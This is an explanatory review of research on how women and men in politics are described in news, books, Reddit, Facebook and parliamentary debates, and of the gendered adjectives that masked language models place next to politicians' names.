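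Older studies have mixed findings on overall tone, with no sign that coverage of women is generally harsher. *Beyond Neutrality* (Andrich, 2025) suggests why a single answer is hard to find. Andrich used language models trained to recognise sentiment to analyse almost 900,000 articles from the 2010s about 1,095 US politicians.

Among politicians with moderate coverage, Democratic women got less negative coverage than Republican men, but more than Democratic men or Republican women. The gender gap therefore seems to be reversed among Republicans, with women getting less negative coverage than men. In most election years, women of both parties received slightly more positive coverage. Highly visible politicians attracted more negative attention, especially if they were women.

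### Profession and political belief

Studies of professional background do not consistently show that journalists write more about men's professions. In the appendix by Van der Pas and Aaldering, eight publications found more coverage of professional background for women, seven found no difference and five found more for men.

In *Selling them Short*, Bauer and Taylor (2023) found the same lean towards women in recent US Senate campaigns. They distinguish explicit gender frames ("hair, hemlines, and husband" coverage) from implicit ones, which judge candidates by standards associated with men.

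*Study finds significant differences in how male and female politicians are covered* (Staloch, 2023) describes an analysis of 9,197 articles from 2018 to 2020 in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The articles covered 12 races between a woman and a man and two between women. In the races between a woman and a man, women got more coverage than men did of their political experience and professional qualifications, or lack of them, and of their family and children.

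Races between two women were the most likely to get coverage about family and similar "feminine" qualifications. This is surprising because neither candidate stood out for being a woman, but the finding is based on only two races.

Bauer (2024), in *Who Covers the Qualifications of Female Candidates*, compared national and local newspapers and again found more coverage of women's political qualifications. Female journalists at local papers were the most likely to write about these qualifications.

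More attention to a woman's career is not necessarily favorable, since reporters may write more about her record because they doubt that she is qualified. It also doesn't prove that individual words about profession are used more often for women, because a reporter can describe a candidate's ten years as a prosecutor without using any adjectives for the candidate. Still, these findings make it hard to argue that news in general reserves professional detail for men.

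There is even less evidence on political belief. The review has no category for labels such as "conservative", "socialist" or "capitalist". Its closest category is coverage of policy issues. Fourteen publications found no difference in this coverage between women and men, 12 found more for men, and four found more for women. Only four of the 12 reported a significant difference.

Dunaway and colleagues studied about 10,000 newspaper articles for one of those four. They found more stories about character in races that included a woman than in races between men, according to Dolan (2013) in *News coverage of female politicians focuses more on character traits*. Because the comparison is between races, some of the extra stories may have been about the woman's male opponent.

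Policy coverage is also a poor substitute for a count of labels. A long article about a senator's hospital plan may never call the senator a socialist, and a passing reference to "the conservative senator" includes a label without discussing policy.

Newer studies don't show whether journalists label men's beliefs more often than women's. The five-million-story study measured traits and had no category for ideology. Conroy and colleagues collected every adjective that their software could link to a candidate but kept only those about warmth or competence, so they presumably excluded "progressive" and "moderate". Counting the discarded adjectives would be an easy way to test the question. Without such counts, the masked models' tendency to put "Bolshevik" and "capitalist" next to men's names can't be properly compared with news writing.

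### Office, party and fame

Journalists may treat two politicians differently for reasons other than gender. A president gets different coverage from a backbencher, and a newcomer gets different coverage from someone who has held a seat for 20 years. If a larger share of women than men are newcomers, a difference between newcomers and veterans can look like a difference between women and men.

In Devitt's 2002 study of candidates for US state governor, women got more personal coverage and men got more coverage of issues. However, much of this difference may have been due to incumbency, according to *Framing gender on the campaign trail*, a research summary from IPPSR at Michigan State University. Journalists have to introduce new candidates to voters, which includes describing their family and background.

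Van der Pas and Aaldering argue that an ideal study would compare politicians who match in office, experience, party size and standing in the polls. It would also account for how hard they seek publicity and how they present themselves. Few studies come close to this standard. Of the 70 that measured the amount of coverage, 52 used no statistical controls.

The gap in the amount of coverage remained in studies with controls. Studies that controlled only for political factors found women about 8 percentage points further behind than studies without controls did, although this difference could be due to chance. The researchers recorded controls only for the amount of coverage, so there is no similar check for coverage of appearance or family.

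Conroy and colleagues studied only candidates for the same party's nomination, so party could not explain the differences in how women and men were covered. Fame could still explain them, because the candidates ranged from a former vice president to people with no political experience. Bauer and Taylor compared opponents in the same Senate races, so the office was the same, and controlled for party, the journalist's gender and how much of each article was about each candidate.

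Most women in Congress are Democrats, so a simple comparison of women with men in US data is partly a comparison of Democrats with Republicans. In the five-million-story study, 158 of the 216 women were Democrats and 55 were Republicans. Andrich found that Democratic women fared worse on tone than Democratic men, while Republican women fared better than Republican men, and a simple comparison would combine these opposite results. Party may also affect comparisons of traits, because journalists may rely on the same cues as voters. In a study of the 2006 US Senate elections, Hayes found that party stereotypes influenced voters' ratings of candidates' traits more than gender stereotypes did.

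What politicians say about themselves is the hardest factor to remove. If a candidate campaigns as a mother of four, a reporter who mentions her children may just be covering the campaign. The University of Florida's *He Says, She Says* tried to separate reporters' choices from candidates' self-descriptions by comparing nearly 600 news articles about the 2020 presidential candidates with 450 press releases. It reports that news coverage of women and men in politics has become more balanced.

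Press releases show only part of how politicians deal with reporters, and few researchers can observe their private conversations. Van der Pas and Aaldering therefore suggest experiments on journalists. Reporters could each write a story from the same facts about an invented candidate, with only the candidate's name changed.

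## How books, social media and parliaments describe them

Writing for editors and an audience may limit what journalists say about politicians. Novelists, Reddit users and members of parliament face different limits. Like the news research, studies of their language find more words about looks in descriptions of women than of men. The findings on profession are less consistent, and the evidence from Reddit suggests that descriptions of men contain more words about it.

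### Books

The largest of these studies, *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, covers women and men in general rather than politicians. The researchers took 22 pairs of nouns, such as "man" and "woman", "king" and "queen" or "waiter" and "waitress", plus "he" and "she", and collected the adjectives and verbs used with them in 3.5 million books. This gave them about 37 million pairs of a noun and an adjective, 41 million pairs of a verb and its subject, and 14 million pairs of a verb and its object.

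The list has emperors and duchesses but no ministers, senators or presidents. The method only works with nouns that reveal a person's gender, and English uses "senator" for both women and men. The results therefore show how authors write about women and men in general and may not apply to politics.

Male nouns appear about twice as often as female ones, and "man" alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the male nouns. Older books often use "man" for any human being, so some of the words counted as describing men presumably describe people of either gender.

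The most typical praise for women includes "pretty", "lovely" and "charming". Criticism follows a similar split, with words such as "ugly", "sullen" and "widowed" for women and "unjust", "violent" and "dishonest" for men. The critical words for men are mostly judgements of behaviour. Many of the neutral words for men concern nationality or institutions, such as "Prussian", "feudal" and "ecclesiastical". These are the closest the books come to the political vocabulary that masked language models put next to men's names, and they may well appear because the list includes kings, dukes and lords.

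Adjectives about the body and feelings were used more for women than for men, a statistically significant difference, but Hoyle and colleagues found fewer differences in verbs. When women were the subject, the verbs were more often about the body than when men were. Women in these books "weep", "faint" and "giggle", while men "fight", "murder" and "succeed". When women or men were the object, no category of verb meaning differed significantly between them. Individual verbs could still differ greatly. The object of "rape", for example, was almost always a woman.

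The overall balance of praise and criticism was nearly the same for both genders. The only significant difference was that adjectives for men were more often neutral.

The researchers also checked whether their rankings match what people regard as typical of women and men. For 63 adjectives that an earlier study had labelled as stereotypically feminine or masculine, the correlation was 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For a larger set of 300 adjectives with graded ratings, it was only 0.33, and the rankings matched the human raters on whether a word leaned feminine or masculine for 64% of the words. So books reflect common stereotypes, but quite loosely.

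All these figures combine romances with military histories, and old books with recent ones. The researchers list this as a limitation, because genre and period affect how writers describe people.

### Finding politicians on Reddit

Marjanovic and colleagues studied 10 million Reddit comments about actual politicians, posted between July 2018 and December 2019 in 24 subreddits (topic forums). About 71% of the comments are from the general forum on US politics, and 89% of the mentions refer to politicians born in the United States. The team added forums for Canada, India and other countries, but the results mostly describe American political talk.

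The team began with a list of 316,743 politicians from Wikidata. One program identified whom words like "she" referred to. Another, called an entity linker, matched each name to a Wikipedia page, so that "Warren" in a comment about the Senate would be linked to Elizabeth Warren's page.

The linker found the right woman only half the time on a test set of 100 comments that the researchers had labelled by hand. After allowing for errors at the other steps, they estimated that they had captured about 31% of the discussion of women politicians in these forums. They call this a gender bias in the processing itself, and suspect that the linker struggled because commenters switch between women's first names, surnames and full names.

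The missing comments may differ from the ones that remain, which could skew the word lists in either direction. A comment that uses only a first name or a nickname is harder to link, and it may also be more familiar or insulting in tone.

Commenters mentioned 6.5% of the women on the list and 6.2% of the men, and the number of comments per politician followed a similar distribution for both. But if the linker missed more comments about women than about men, the average woman may have received more attention than the average man.

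### Bodies, clothes and job titles

The volunteers' sorting of the 100 most skewed words for each gender, ranked by entity-based PMI, gave these totals:

| Category | Among the 100 words for women | Among the 100 words for men |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 19 | 3 |
| Clothing | 7 | 0 |
| Family | 6 | 0 |
| Profession and belief | 7 | 20 |
| Other personal attributes | 18 | 13 |

The gaps for body words and for profession and belief were statistically significant, but the gap for personal attributes was not. Most of the remaining words were insults or fitted no category.

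Some words on the full lists, which Marjanovic and colleagues published in an appendix, are weak evidence of attitudes. "Stepmother" and "aunty" are on the women's list because they refer to women by definition. "Childless" and "hubby" are stronger evidence, since men can also lack children or have husbands. The men's list has no "stepfather" or "uncle", but the team's cut-off for rare words may have removed them.

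Job titles raise the same problem. The women's few profession words are nearly all gendered titles such as "congresswoman" and "spokeswoman", and the men's include "congressman", "chairman" and "businessman". A congresswoman and a congressman do the same job. But the men's list also has "envoy", "chancellor", "founder" and "mogul", which could describe anyone, and the women's list has no equivalents. So men probably do get more profession words, though the difference is smaller than the totals suggest.

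The belief words for men include "constitutionalist", "federalist", "secular" and "nationalistic". None of them is masculine by definition, so they are better evidence than the job titles. They are also similar to "Bolshevik" and "capitalist". But there are only eight belief words for men and three for women, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Words about women's looks were mostly complimentary in books but mainly neutral or negative on Reddit, where they included "brunette", "facelift", "frumpy" and "horseface".

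That doesn't mean commenters were harsher on women overall. Negative words were about equally common on both lists. The team also scored whole comments using a dictionary that rates how pleasant words are from 0 to 1. Comments about men averaged 0.325, and comments about women averaged 0.314. The gap in how much power the words conveyed was similarly small. Both differences are statistically significant because there were millions of comments, but the researchers consider them negligible.

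These scores cover every word in a comment, so an angry defence of a politician can count as negative. This makes them a poor guide to what commenters thought of the politician, though it seems unlikely to hide a large difference between women and men.

### First names and surnames

The names commenters used for politicians differed much more by gender. Commenters used the surname alone in 70% of mentions of men and 22% of mentions of women. They used the first name alone in 2% of mentions of men and 25% of mentions of women, and the full name in 17% and 41%, respectively. The researchers interpreted the use of first names as a possible lack of respect.

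Donald Trump accounts for part of the gap. When Marjanovic and colleagues excluded every comment that mentioned him, the surname share for men fell to 53%. The odds that a commenter would use only a surname dropped from 8.1 times as high for men as for women to 4.4 times, which is still a large difference.

Nicknames also complicate the comparison. Most of Senator Bernard Sanders's supporters call him "Bernie", but the team compared names with those in Wikidata and counted nicknames as "other". This understates how often commenters call men by their first names. It can't explain the whole difference, though. About 11% of mentions of men used some other name, and even if all of those were familiar first names, the first-name share for men would be 13%, well below the 25% for women.

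Writers also have a practical reason to use "Hillary", since "Clinton" could mean either of two famous politicians. The study didn't separate such uses from disrespectful ones.

### Left, right and alt-right forums

The team compared three groups of partisan forums. The left-leaning group included forums for Democrats and socialists, and the right-leaning group included forums for conservatives and libertarians. The third was a single forum, The_Donald, which the researchers class as alt-right and Reddit later banned.

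Words about the body appeared on the women's list in all three groups and never on the men's. They were most common on The_Donald, where the odds that a word on the women's list was about the body were eight times as high as on the left. That estimate is very rough (95% confidence interval from under 2 to almost 37) because each list had only 50 words. On the left and right, words on the women's list were more often about personal attributes.

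On left-leaning forums, words about profession and belief were strongly skewed towards men. The skew was also significant on The_Donald. It was not significant on the right-leaning forums, because the men's list there contained fewer profession words, not because the women's list contained more.

Commenters in every group were more likely to use first names for women than for men. With Trump excluded, the odds were 5.7 times as high for women among commenters on the left, 7.8 times among those on the right and 10.4 times among those on The_Donald.

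The comparison can't establish that sexist language increases towards the right. The forums discuss different politicians, and The_Donald was less formal than many of the others. Its moderators may have allowed comments that moderators elsewhere would have deleted.

### Looks and leadership on Facebook

In *A Leader and a Lady?*, Andrich and Domahidi (2023) analysed 13.9 million Facebook comments on posts by members of the US Congress. They used word embeddings, which were also used in the study of five million news stories, to measure how closely 516 politicians were associated with different groups of traits. Each politician counted once, and 103 were women.

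| Group of traits | Women's average | Men's average |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine looks | 0.185 | 0.161 |
| Feminine personality | 0.140 | 0.134 |
| Masculine looks | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Masculine personality | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| Leadership | 0.167 | 0.157 |
| Competence | 0.185 | 0.169 |
| Empathy | 0.173 | 0.148 |
| Integrity | 0.219 | 0.215 |

After accounting for party, women had significantly higher scores than men for leadership, competence, empathy, and feminine looks and personality. Women's and men's scores for integrity did not differ significantly. Scores for masculine looks and personality varied by party rather than gender, with Republicans scoring higher than Democrats.

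Facebook users wrote more about women's looks than men's, but no less about women's abilities. This does not fit well with the idea that attention to appearance reduces attention to competence. The effects are small. The gender difference is about a quarter of the typical spread between politicians for leadership and nearly half for feminine looks.

Only the comparison between women and men is informative here. Men also scored higher on feminine looks than on masculine looks, which would be odd if the scores measured descriptions of the men themselves. Andrich and Domahidi point out that words such as "beautiful" and "adorable" are used in many contexts and may appear near a politician's name without referring to the politician. For example, a comment about a politician's beautiful family photo would count toward that politician's score for feminine looks.

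The choice of comments also matters because they respond to politicians' posts, which the dataset doesn't include. If women posted more about their achievements as leaders, their followers may have echoed them. The commenters also probably include many supporters.

As in the news study, the method cannot separate praise from accusation. "Honest" was among the words most closely associated with Hillary Clinton (0.343) and had almost the same score for Trump (0.338). Many commenters were presumably questioning the honesty of one or the other.

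Clinton and Trump also reverse part of the general result. Trump scored higher than Clinton on leadership, competence, empathy and integrity, as well as on masculine personality. The researchers take this as evidence that people associate the highest offices with masculinity, but two people are far too few to test that. The contrast does show that judging the treatment of women in politics from the best-known woman would be misleading.

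### Two centuries of parliamentary debate

Social media cover only a few recent years, so they can't show how the language has changed. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) covers a much longer period, but is about arguments over women's political rights rather than descriptions of individual politicians.

They searched the record of British parliamentary debates from 1803 to 2005 for speeches that mentioned women near words about voting, and found 6,531 in the House of Commons. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, then classified 2,942 of these speeches as relevant. It labelled 74% of the relevant speeches as supporting women's political rights, 19% as opposing them and the rest as doing both.

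The researchers also used the model to look for two kinds of sexism that psychologists distinguish. Hostile sexism degrades women or seeks to control them. Benevolent sexism praises women for qualities such as purity or tenderness, in ways that confine them to certain roles. An MP named Labouchere gave a hostile example in 1905: "Women were nervous, emotional, and had very little sense of proportion." In 1992 Ian Paisley welcomed a woman as Speaker of the House by saying that "a woman has a tenderness that some males do not have", which the researchers count as benevolent sexism.

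The model detected sexism in 54% of the speeches against women's rights and 21% of those in favour. Opponents often combined both kinds of sexism, while supporters' sexism was almost always benevolent. This resembles the language in the book study, where authors wrote about women's feelings and praised women for being "chaste" and "gentle".

Hostile sexism became rarer over time, appearing in 60% of the sexist speeches from 1870 to 1899 but 27% to 30% after 1929. Benevolent sexism appeared in about three-quarters or more of the sexist speeches throughout. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that open hostility became less acceptable in Parliament while flattering generalisations persisted.

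Most of the fall has a simpler explanation, which is that opponents came to make a smaller share of the speeches. They made 35% of the relevant speeches in 1870–1899 and 6% after 1950. Opponents used hostile sexism in about 44% of their speeches, compared with 4% for supporters. If opponents, supporters and those in between had each kept their average rates throughout, the change in who spoke would still have cut the hostile share from about 56% to 29%. There is therefore little reason to think that either side became politer.

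Sexism is also hard to identify in old speeches. Two researchers labelled 300 of them independently, and their agreement was only about 0.3 for each kind of sexism, roughly half that of the volunteers who sorted the Reddit words. The researchers then settled on final labels through discussion. Compared with those labels, the model was usually right when it flagged a speech but missed more than half of the sexist ones, so the true rates are probably higher than the model's. In the final labels, 77% of opposing speeches and 38% of supporting ones contained sexism, so the contrast between the two sides doesn't depend on the model.

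This history affects any large collection of text that mixes periods, including the books that Hoyle and colleagues analysed. A collection with many Victorian texts will contain more open contempt for women in public life than one of the same size from the past 50 years.

### What holds across the sources

The parliamentary speeches concern women as a group, so they don't allow a direct comparison of women and men in office. The other sources compare as follows:

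| Part of the pattern | Books (people in general) | News | Reddit | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks | More for women, often as praise | More for women in most studies | More for women, mostly neutral or negative | More for women |
| Family | No separate test | More for women in most studies | On the women's list only | No test |
| Profession | No separate test | Mixed, leaning towards women | Leans towards men | No test |
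| Political belief | No separate test | No direct count | Leans towards men, on very few words | No test |
| Overall tone | Little difference | Mixed | Negligible difference | No test |

The attention to women's looks is the most secure result, because it appears in all four kinds of text and the methods have different weaknesses. Embeddings can link a woman to a "beautiful" that describes something else, but software that parses grammar rarely makes that mistake. A few famous women can distort a campaign study, but entity-based PMI gives them no more weight than anyone else. Whether the words are flattering varies.

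Family is nearly as consistent a theme where researchers have tested for it, and it also appears in sources outside the table. Marjanovic and colleagues review earlier research which found that Wikipedia biographies of women contain more words about relationships and family than those of men. This is especially relevant because Wikipedia was part of BERT's training text.

Whether profession is linked more with women or with men depends on the source. Reporters often write more about women's careers than men's, while Reddit's most gendered profession words lean towards men. Both can be true because reporters have to introduce candidates to readers, whereas commenters arguing about a well-known politician do not. The news studies also mostly count passages about a person's background, while the Reddit study counts single words. A language model that reserves professional words for men would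 resemble Reddit more than the news.

The evidence on political belief is the most limited, because only the Reddit study counted words about it, and that study looked at just the 100 most gendered words for women and the 100 for men. The team has published the Reddit comments it collected, so other researchers could count labels such as "socialist" and "conservative" across the whole collection.

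## What masked language models put next to politicians' names

Stańczak and colleagues found that, in English, the models associated "blonde" with women and "capitalist" with men. Words about women's looks also appeared in other languages, but which gender got the more favourable words varied by language.

The team posted the experiment as a preprint in 2021 and published it in a journal in 2023. The models date from 2018 to 2020 and are now outdated. They are far smaller than the chat models of 2026 and weren't designed to write whole texts. The experiment still matters because it is the largest test of which words language models associate with politicians.

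### Names, blanks and word lists

The team took the names from Wikidata, using politicians with a recorded gender and a date of birth before 2001. In English, about 1% of the politicians had no recorded gender. The team also left out two animals that had run for election, which Wikidata lists as a "female organism" and a "male organism".

The English list has about 251,000 people, including 66 of other genders. The journal version calls these 66 non-binary, although most are transgender women. The lists for the other languages are slightly longer, with up to about 287,000 names in French. Women make up a little under a fifth of each list.

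The prompt was only a politician's name and a blank. The blank came before the name in English, Chinese, Hindi and Russian and after it in Arabic, French and Spanish, matching the usual position of adjectives in each language.

Earlier tests used short sentences such as "Person is [blank]". The researchers avoided these because even a simple sentence can affect which word the model chooses. Spanish, for example, has two verbs for "to be", and "estar" suggests a passing state. "Obama está bueno" implies that Obama is good-looking, not that he is a good person. The researchers also considered putting the names into real sentences, but the other words in each sentence would have influenced the model's choice.

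For each name, the researchers kept 20 adjectives and 20 verbs in English, and up to 100 adjectives and 20 verbs in the other languages. They expected the English models to use a wider vocabulary, so fewer words per name would give a list of similar size.

### The models and their training text

The team tested 11 English models from five families and six multilingual models from three. Many came in several sizes, such as base and large.

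| Family | Versions tested | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2 | Wikipedia and books |
| ALBERT | 4 | Wikipedia and books |
| BERTweet | 1 | 855 million tweets |
| RoBERTa | 2 | Wikipedia, books, news, web pages and stories |
| XLNet | 2 | Wikipedia, books, news and web pages |
| Multilingual BERT | 2 | Wikipedia |
| XLM | 2 | Wikipedia |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 2 | Web pages |

Only RoBERTa and XLNet were trained on a dedicated news collection. XLM-RoBERTa was trained on text from Common Crawl, a broad collection of web pages that presumably includes news sites. For BERT, ALBERT and two of the multilingual families, Wikipedia is the most likely source of anything learned about a particular politician. The team's assumption that the politicians' names appeared in the training data relies on Wikipedia, so it doesn't cover BERTweet, which wasn't trained on Wikipedia.

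The team couldn't check this from a model's vocabulary because the models split most names into pieces. BERT, for example, splits "Narendra Modi" into five.

### The most gendered English adjectives

Stańczak and colleagues published the 15 adjectives with the largest difference in PMI between women and men, combining all the English models. They fall into rough themes:

| Theme | Adjectives, with PMI for women and for men |
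|---|---|
| Looks | blonde (1.7, -2.2), beautiful (1.5, -1.4), lovely (1.5, -1.6) |
| Marriage and pregnancy | divorced (1.5, -2.4), marital (1.4, -1.8), pregnant (1.4, -2.5) |
| Femininity | feminine (1.6, -1.7) |
| Weakness or dislike | fragile (1.7, -2.0), dreadful (1.6, -1.3), irrelevant (1.5, -1.5) |
| No clear theme | stormy (1.6, -1.8), ambiguous (1.5, -1.4), translucent (1.4, -2.1) |
| Political belief | Bolshevik (-3.1, 0.1), capitalist (-3.4, 0.2) |

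Thirteen of the 15 words lean towards women, and the other two lean very strongly towards men. "Capitalist" scores -3.4, which means that women, who make up 18% of the politicians, received only about 0.6% of its uses. The researchers also name "hysterical" as typical of women and "fascist" as typical of men, without giving PMI scores for either.

Some of these scores are not quite consistent. The scores for "pregnant" imply that 72% of its uses were for women and 7% for men, and the 66 other politicians are far too few to account for the remaining 21%. The published scores may be averages over several models, in which case the shares they imply would not have to add up to 100%. Either way, multiples such as "fifty times as likely" are rough, although it is clear which gender each word leans toward.

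For the politicians of other genders, the highest-scoring adjectives were "smaller", "militant" and "distinctive". The researchers found no pattern in these words and attributed this to the lack of data. In a group of 66 people, a few uses of an adjective are enough to give it a very high score.

### Praise, criticism and neutral words

The team's second analysis used the statistical model that separates words by sentiment. It produced these lists of the ten adjectives with the highest deviation scores, in descending order, with the first and last scores shown:

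| Sentiment | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | divorced (3.4), bella, fragile, women, couple, mere, next, another, lower, naughty (2.9) | stolen (1.5), American, forbidden, first, undergraduate, fascist, tragic, great, insulting, out (1.4) |
| Neutral | bella (3.1), women, misty, maternal, pregnant, agriculture, divorced, couple, female, blonde (2.9) | based (1.2), archeological, hilly, variable, embroider, Filipino, distinguishing, retail, socially, bottled (1.0) |
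| Positive | beautiful (3.2), lovely, beloved, sweet, pregnant, female, translucent, dear, marry, educated (2.9) | bold (1.4), vital, renowned, mighty, modest, independent, monumental, like, support, notable (1.3) |

These are the headings in the journal version. The preprint swapped "neutral" and "positive", so anyone quoting from it would present "beautiful" as a neutral word.

The lists of positive words differ most clearly. The words for women are largely about beauty and affection, and only "educated" describes an accomplishment. The words for men are about character ("bold", "independent") and reputation ("renowned", "notable").

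Political belief almost disappears in this analysis. Of the 30 words for men, only "fascist" is clearly about ideology, since "American" and "Filipino" are nationalities. The claim that the models describe men by their beliefs therefore rests on a few striking words with high PMI differences, not on a theme across the men's lists.

Women's scores are much higher than men's. A deviation of 3.2 multiplies a word's weight by about 25, while one of 1.4 multiplies it by about four. The base rate explains part of this difference, as it does for PMI.

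The researchers add that neutral words got onto the negative list because men's scores were low, which may be why "first" is there. They also found that the models often put men's typical words next to women's names, but did the reverse less often. This suggests that the models have a general vocabulary for politicians and an additional one for women.

### Feelings, minds and overall tone

Two differences were significant in the supersense tests, which covered the top 100 adjectives for each gender. Negative adjectives for men were more often about feelings, such as "angry", and positive adjectives for men were more often about the mind, such as "intelligent".

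The team showed results only for the models in which these differences were significant, so the differences may not hold for all 11. It reported no significant difference for the body class, even though words about looks are prominent among the women's top adjectives. The strict threshold may have hidden a real difference, but the experiment's best-known result comes from people reading ranked lists, and the formal test does not support it.

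The researchers also compared the overall tone of the top 100 adjectives. They used analysis of variance, a method that estimates how much of the variation in a result goes with each of several factors, here a model's family and its size. Their estimates imply the following shares for the base version of each family:

| Family | Negative, men | Negative, women | Positive, men | Positive, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
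| ALBERT | 39% | 28% | 21% | 28% |
| BERT | 37% | 28% | 21% | 27% |
| BERTweet | 45% | 29% | 21% | 27% |
| RoBERTa | 30% | 29% | 21% | 27% |
| XLNet | 50% | 37% | 22% | 24% |

In every model family, the adjectives for men were more often negative and less often positive than those for women. Stańczak and colleagues suspect that a few strongly positive words for women, such as "beloved" and "marry", cause the gap. If so, the more positive tone toward women partly reflects the stereotype, because praise for a woman's charm counts as positive.

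RoBERTa and XLNet were both trained on news, but RoBERTa shows almost no gap between women and men in negative words, while XLNet shows a large one and uses the most negative words for both genders. News in the training text therefore doesn't by itself predict the tone. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of a model's design from that of its training text, because the model families differ in both.

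### Very little on verbs

The models produced as many English verbs as adjectives, but the published results cover the verbs in much less detail. The team reported no significant differences between women and men in verb supersenses and did not publish a ranked list of verbs for either.

Only five verbs have PMI scores: "approach", "await", "escape", "crush" and "capture". Their scores for women and men are all between -0.3 and 0.5. The team picked these verbs because they were typical of the 66 politicians of other genders, so the scores can't show which verbs differ most between women and men.

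Outside English, the researchers mention two verbs for men in negative contexts, "sentence" in Chinese and "arrest" in Russian. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models use verbs of action for men and verbs of feeling for women, or whether they link women in politics with aggressive verbs.

### Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish

The multilingual models again linked women with looks and a pleasant manner. "Beautiful" and "sweet" were common for women in English, French and Chinese, and "attentive" was typical in Russian. Men's words included "knowledgeable", "serious" and, in Arabic, "prophetic". Men's positive words included "successful" in Arabic and "rich" in Arabic and Russian, and their negative words included "difficult" in Chinese and Russian and "serious" in French and Hindi. The Russian words in general included harsh ones such as "criminal" and "evil".

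The researchers write that positive words for women were mostly about appearance, but the Spanish list, the only full ranked list the paper prints for these languages, doesn't fit that claim well. Of the top ten positive adjectives for women, only "bonito" (pretty) is plainly about looks. The others include "paciente" (patient), "activo" (active), "dulce" (sweet) and "brillante" (brilliant). "Paciente" and "mejor" (better or best) are in the top ten for both women and men.

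Grammar also affected the Spanish results, even though the team reduced words to their dictionary forms. "Fundadora" (female founder), "protegida" (female protégé) and "amiga" (female friend) kept their feminine endings and appear among the women's top words. This probably reflects Spanish grammar more than any attitude to women.

In some cases the vocabulary was too small for a useful comparison. According to the appendix in Stańczak's thesis, multilingual BERT produced only 53 distinct adjectives in Chinese, the same number for women as for men. One version produced only 30 in Hindi.

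The team kept up to 100 adjectives per name, so every politician presumably received the same 53 or 30 adjectives. The results for women and men could then differ only in the probability the model gave each adjective, and a list of the 100 most gendered adjectives would have to include every one. By contrast, one XLM model produced more than 1,000 Spanish adjectives for each gender.

The team had no supersense lists for these languages, so it used a program that automatically groups words whose numerical representations in a model are similar. Every language had a group of words typically associated with women, such as "beautiful", and groups of nationalities for both women and men. Overall, though, words for women and words for men were spread fairly evenly across the groups. They covered similar broad topics but differed in the particular words used.

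### Tone depends on the language

The tone of the adjectives varied much more between languages than the theme of looks did. The team's estimates imply these shares for multilingual BERT:

| Language | Negative, men | Negative, women | Positive, men | Positive, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 33% | 40% | 35% |
| Chinese | 28% | 27% | 46% | 45% |
| English | 40% | 30% | 18% | 25% |
| French | 33% | 39% | 32% | 31% |
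| Hindi | 30% | 35% | 32% | 30% |
| Russian | 29% | 30% | 24% | 28% |
| Spanish | 28% | 29% | 48% | 41% |

In English, the models put more favourable words next to women's names than next to men's. The reverse was true in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, although some of the gaps were small. In Russian, the words next to women's names were slightly more often positive and slightly more often negative, and the researchers found no significant pattern in Chinese. A study of English alone would have concluded that language models describe women in politics more favourably than men.

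The paper contradicts itself on French. The researchers group French with the languages in which women are described less positively, but elsewhere they write that French words, like English ones, were often more negative for men. But they estimate that 39% of the French words were negative for women, compared with 33% for men.

They probably misread a comparison with Arabic, the baseline language in their analysis. French and English are the only languages in which the words for men were more negative than in Arabic, but that doesn't mean the words for men were more negative than the words for women.

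The French estimates also contain an apparent misprint. The published effect of French on positive words for women is -0.350, which would make the share of positive words negative. The shares add up to 100% only if the effect is -0.035, and the 31% in the table is based on that value.

Stańczak's thesis describes three further checks on negative tone. The first covered only politicians from countries where the language is official, the second covered the 10,000 politicians whom Wikipedia mentions most, and the third compared those born before 1946 with those born later. None showed a clear difference, except that English words were somewhat more negative for politicians from English-speaking countries. The researchers suggest this is because those politicians are better known. These checks make it less likely that fame or generation explains the results on tone, but they did not cover whether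 the use of words such as "beautiful" or "divorced" depends on fame or generation.

### Are larger models more biased?

Stańczak and colleagues concluded that larger models were not significantly more biased than smaller ones. This surprised them because Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) had found in *StereoSet* that stereotyping tends to increase with model size.

StereoSet consists of about 17,000 test items on gender, profession, race and religion. In one, a model has to complete "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" with "soft", "determined" or "fish". The nonsense option tests whether the model favours words that make sense in the sentence. The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model rates the stereotype as more likely than its opposite, so an unbiased model would score 50.

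The score rose between the smaller and larger versions of BERT (from 58.3 to 59.3), RoBERTa (from 50.5 to 54.8), and GPT-2, an early model that writes word by word (from 56.4 to 60.1). It barely changed for XLNet. Models in the same family learned from the same text, so differences in training text can't explain the increases. Nadeem and colleagues argue that as a model gets better at predicting ordinary text, it also gets better at predicting the stereotypes in it.

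The politicians experiment is weaker evidence against this than it may seem, because its analysis of model size measured tone, not stereotyping. A model that called every woman "beautiful" and every man "brilliant" would be extremely stereotyped but equally positive about both.

Even on tone, the English estimates don't clearly support the conclusion. For ALBERT, the gap between men's and women's shares of negative adjectives is 11 percentage points in the base version, 7 in the next size up, then 13, and 20 in the largest. Most of the final increase comes from the adjectives for men, which were significantly more negative in the largest version than in the base. The researchers did not report a test of the gap itself.

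"Larger" is also imprecise here, because the largest ALBERT has 223 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), fewer than the 340 million in the larger BERT. The conclusion looks safer for the multilingual models, in which size changed each share by at most slightly more than one percentage point.

Later research shows that the answer depends on the test. Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, gave models from the RoBERTa and T5 families sentences such as "[blank] worked as an engineer" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she". Larger models linked occupations more strongly with the gender that dominates them in US employment statistics.

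Tal and colleagues then tested how well models identify whom a pronoun refers to. Larger models changed their answer less often when "he" was replaced with "she", but when they did make this error, it was more likely to follow the stereotype.

*Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) tested three newer model families on questions about social groups. Larger models answered more accurately, but bias did not rise or fall consistently with size.

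By contrast, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, found that among 19 models, larger ones showed more bias when they had to choose between groups. Making models choose between Mary and James, for example, revealed much stronger preferences than asking "Should the school hire Mary?" The politicians experiment gave each model one name at a time, so it may have missed a bias that appears only in direct comparisons.

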